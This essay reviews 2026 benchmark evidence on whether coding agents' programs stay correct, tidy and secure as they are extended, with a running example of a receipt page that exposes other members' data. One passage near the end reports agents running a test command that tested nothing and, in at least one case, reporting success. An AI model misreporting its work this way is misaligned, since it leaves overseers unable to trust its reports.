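A program can pass all its tests on delivery and still be wrong in some untested way, insecure, or hard to change. The best evidence from 2026 is about how hard programs are to change. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly extended programs they had written themselves. They got the core features right in 64.6% of first rounds and 35.5% of last rounds. However, in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents did about as well on their own code as on human developers' code, as long as the agents' code still passed the earlier tests.

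Suppose an agent builds a website where members of a sports club pay their fees. The tests sign up a member, log in, make a payment and open the receipt, and they all pass. Each receipt's web address ends in a number, such as 1041. A member who changes the number to 1042 sees another member's name, home address and payment, because the program checks that the visitor has logged in but not whose receipt it is. The site does everything the club asked for, and none of the tests covers this fault. The site may also be hard to change. If the agent copied the fee calculation into six pages, anyone adding a family discount must find and update all six copies.

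### Agents extending their own programs

Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write 36 Python programs, each in three to eight rounds, 196 rounds in total. In each round, the agent gets a new part of the specification and its code from the round before, but not the earlier conversation. One program, a tool for searching source code, starts with text searches in Python files, then has to handle JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, fix what it finds, and finally support Go, Rust and Java. An agent that builds the first version around Python alone has to rework much of it in the second round and again in the fifth.

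No agent passed every test in every round for any of the 36 programs. GPT-5.5 did best, but its code passed all the tests so far in only 14.8% of the rounds. This measure is harsh because one early mistake can make every later round fail. GPT-5.5 passed all the tests for the new features in 28.1% of the rounds. It passed the core tests, which cover what the specification states or shows, in 66.8%.

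The code also got messier. Duplication grew by 96% between the first and last rounds, and more of the logic piled up in a few large functions. Orlanski and colleagues call this piling-up erosion. To measure it, they give each function f a mass:

mass(f) = C(f) × √L(f)

C(f) is the number of independent routes through the function, about one more than the number of decisions in it, and L(f) is its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with more than 10 routes. Suppose a program has ten short functions, each with 16 lines and 3 routes, and one long function with 100 lines and 21 routes. The short functions have a total mass of 120 and the long one has a mass of 210, so erosion is 210/330, or 64%. The agents' programs averaged 68%, while 473 human-written Python projects averaged 34%.

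The falling pass rates don't prove that messy code causes failures. Later rounds may require harder features, and no agent starts the last round from a clean program for comparison. An agent that crashes partway through a program also scores zero for every remaining round.

### Newer models, more effort and better instructions

Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* leaderboard includes several newer models. The table's three test-result columns give the share of rounds each model passed. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate others or match a list of wasteful patterns, and it averaged 19% in the human projects.

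| Model and effort | All tests so far | New tests | Core tests | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, high | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 76% | 48% | $2.17 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 49% | 32% | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 66% | 38% | $3.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 47% | 24% | $7.91 |
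| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 70% | 35% | $0.99 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 50% | 24% | $4.17 |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 70% | 23% | $1.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 56% | 16% | $3.87 |

On the strictest measure, GPT-6 Astra's best result beats GPT-5.5's by only three rounds out of 196. The tests may partly explain why the gain is so small. Orlanski and colleagues checked that the tests matched the specifications, but agents still have to infer edge cases that the specification doesn't state. Scores that hardly move as models improve were a sign of unfair tests in *NL2Repo-Bench*, and they may be one here too.

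More effort made the code tidier but had a small and inconsistent effect on correctness. Between medium and extra high effort, erosion fell from 70% to 50% for Opus 5.5 and from 70% to 56% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's pass rates rose by two or three percentage points, while Opus 5.5's dropped by about two. The cost per round roughly tripled for Astra and quadrupled for Opus 5.5.

Asking agents for clean code also made their code tidier. When Orlanski and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid, its erosion fell from 49% to 21%, which is below the human average. But the share of rounds in which it passed all the tests so far also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In general, agents given such instructions started with better code, but the instructions didn't slow its decline. GPT-5.4 was an exception, as its code became tidier from start to finish. The leaderboard gives only averages over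 all rounds, so it can't show whether newer models slow the decline or just start with better code.

### Long series of changes to real projects

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on larger programs written by people. It gave agents 9 to 23 substantial changes to make, one after another, to each of seven open-source projects in five programming languages. An average change affects 27 files and has 17 new tests, while 6,218 existing tests must keep passing.

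The score combines R, the share of new tests that the agent gets to pass, with a measure of how safely it works:

P = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

Here, "fixed" is the number of new tests that now pass and "broken" is the number of old tests that now fail. The score is 2PR / (P + R). If an agent gets all 17 new tests to pass but breaks 17 old ones, which is less than 0.3% of the existing tests, P is 18/35 and the score falls to 68%.

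Models scored above 80% when each change started from the developers' own code. When they had to build on their own earlier changes, the best score was 38.0%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The agents added features at a steady rate, but they also kept breaking old ones and left many broken, a problem that Carlini's C compiler had too.

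### Broken code and messy code

Pan and colleagues separated the effect of an agent's own code from task difficulty. They built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. An agent made each later change twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from its own. The table shows the share of changes after which the program passed all the tests up to that point, for five coding systems with two models.

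| State of the agent's own code before the change | Number of changes | Starting from developers' code | Starting from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some earlier tests fail | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
| All earlier tests pass | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |
| All changes | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% |

The 1.9% is low partly by definition, because an agent that starts with a fault must also repair it, without being told it exists. But existing faults also interfered with new work. Agents starting from faulty agent-written code completed the new task itself 7.6 percentage points less often than when they started from the developers' code. This gap disappeared when the agent-written code had no known faults.

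This is the best evidence that messy agent-written code is harmless to the next agent, but each sequence has only three changes, and the developers' typical change was 17 lines in one file. Duplication that causes trouble only after twenty changes wouldn't show up. The models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, are also not the strongest available.

The experiment probably overstates how often agents leave faults behind, because the agents never saw the earlier tests, whereas a real project normally keeps its tests with the code. About a quarter of the inherited failures involved missing names or mismatched function arguments, and some of those may be differences in naming more than faults.

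Code that passes the earlier tests can still fail when the project is extended. In one sequence, an agent had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the xrange function. The developers had defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent changed only the lines the task required. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next. Later code from the project's history used xrange again, so the agent's version failed 8 of 10 tests at the step for adding an unrelated feature. The comparison was a little unfair to the agent, because the developers had written that later code with their own replacement in mind.

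### Whether a larger window slows the decline

*Agentic Software* (2026) argues that agents lose track of rules that apply across a whole system once the code outgrows their effective context. It gives no measurements of this effect, although the explanation is plausible for very large programs. This explanation can't account for most of the failures Pan and colleagues found, because their median project has 1,744 lines, or about 17,000 tokens, which is less than 2% of a million-token window.

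A better model seems to help more than a larger context window. In *SWE-Milestone*, three Gemini models with million-token windows scored between 23.3% and 24.3%, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 36.3%. Opus 4.5 scored 25.9% in the same harness as Opus 4.6, although the newer model may also have had a larger window. None of these experiments gave the same model windows of different sizes.

A larger window could still save some work because it would need compacting less often. Deng and colleagues found that agents read and searched the code much more right after a compaction, apparently to recover what the summary had left out.

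### Working code that fits the project

Developers often reject working code because it is bloated or ignores the project's conventions. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* tests for both problems with 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, using instructions that resemble short messages from a colleague. A solution counts as a basic solve if it passes tests of its behaviour. To count as a tasteful solve, it must also meet task-specific requirements, avoid unnecessary code, follow the project's conventions, and compare reasonably well with an expert's solution. Two language models judge the code's quality and its fit with the project, and Snorkel AI deliberately set the pass marks low.

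Ehrenberg's *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of the tasks on the basic measure but only 34.7% tastefully, so 44% of its working solutions failed on quality. The table includes later results from Snorkel AI's leaderboard.

| Model | Basic solves | Tasteful solves | Share of basic solves that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |
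| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |

Correctness and quality don't always improve together. Opus 5 scored 18 points higher than Opus 4.8 on the basic measure but only 4 points higher on the tasteful one. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 only on the tasteful measure, and that gain amounts to about four tasks, so it may be partly luck.

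All 12 projects have at least 148,000 lines. At ten tokens per line, that is too many for a million-token window, so an agent may break a convention because it never opened the files that follow it. A larger window could help with that. A generated project has no human conventions to break at first, but the same problem arises if an agent handles errors differently in different parts of the program.

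### Security and human review

None of these four benchmarks reports a separate security score, so a high score on any of them is weak evidence that a program is secure. Ordinary tests check that a program does what it should, but they don't establish that it will never do what it shouldn't, whatever a visitor types. The club's receipt page could score perfectly for tidy code and still show other members' addresses. To find that fault, someone has to think to try another member's receipt number, or tell an agent to attack the site.

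An agent's report that the tests passed is not enough reason to trust a project. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026), agents were asked to fix a bug in projects whose instruction files contained an outdated line. They fixed it in nearly every run, but some followed the outdated line and ran a test command that tested nothing, and in at least one case the agent then reported success. Agents also tended to work around an outdated folder name without correcting it, which left the next agent with the same problem. They might have corrected the instructions if asked, since their task was only to fix the code.

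People can review the code themselves, but this takes far longer than generating it. If a careful reader gets through 300 lines an hour, reviewing the median E2E-SWE project takes about 25 hours. The Rust version of Bun, which agents produced in 11 days, would take 2,600 hours, more than a year of full-time work. Understandably, Sumner relied on other agents to review it, and Willison read almost none of the code for Battle Drones. Skipping the review is a reasonable risk for a game that runs in a browser and stores nothing important, but someone should at least read the parts of the club's website that handle logins, payments and personal data.

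Pan and colleagues advise developers to run all earlier tests after every change, and consider this more important than reviewing code for style. Their results support that advice for keeping a program easy to extend, but they didn't study security.

### Rebuilding instead of maintaining

Orlanski and colleagues found that human code erodes too, with erosion rising over time in 53% of the human projects, compared with 77% of the agents' runs. Erosion also rose about five times as fast per step in the agents' runs, but the steps aren't equivalent. An agent's round adds major features to a new program, while a human project may already have hundreds of thousands of lines, so a single change has little effect on its average.

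Agents can also do some of the maintenance. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had agents clean up poor code according to automatic rules, and agents can write tests for each feature they add. In *SWE-Milestone*, the agents with the worst results edited the same files repeatedly and rarely ran tests. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding that unrepaired faults cause most of the harm.

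A bolder reply is that a cheap program doesn't need maintenance, because an agent can rebuild it from an updated specification. The output for an average E2E-SWE project cost about $8.75 with Claude Fable 5, less than many programmers earn in an hour. *SlopCodeBench* provides little evidence about this option because it excludes problems that leading agents could solve in a single attempt, which are the ones where rebuilding works best.

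Claude Fable 5.2 rebuilt Toumbourou's beat 'em up mostly from scratch. Rebuilding can also work for larger programs if they have a thorough manual and many tests, as Cursor's SQLite experiment showed.

But rebuilding a program means maintaining its specification and tests instead of its code. If the owner requests forty small changes over a year and nobody adds them to the specification, the next version will lose some of them. Willison chose many of Battle Drones' features after playing it, so rebuilding it from the original idea would produce a different game.

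Each new version can also contain new faults. Claude Opus 5 failed in 32.3% of its E2E-SWE attempts. If three attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.323³, or 97%. The real figure is lower because if one attempt at a hard project fails, the others are more likely to fail too. The owner also needs good tests to tell which attempt succeeded.

Rebuilding is therefore most practical for small games, prototypes, file converters and personal tools, which store little data and can be checked by one person in an evening. It is much riskier for software that handles money or personal data, or that other programs depend on. A new version of the club's website would have to read the old payment records and keep members' existing logins working. Someone would also have to check again that changing 1041 to 1042 doesn't open a stranger's receipt.
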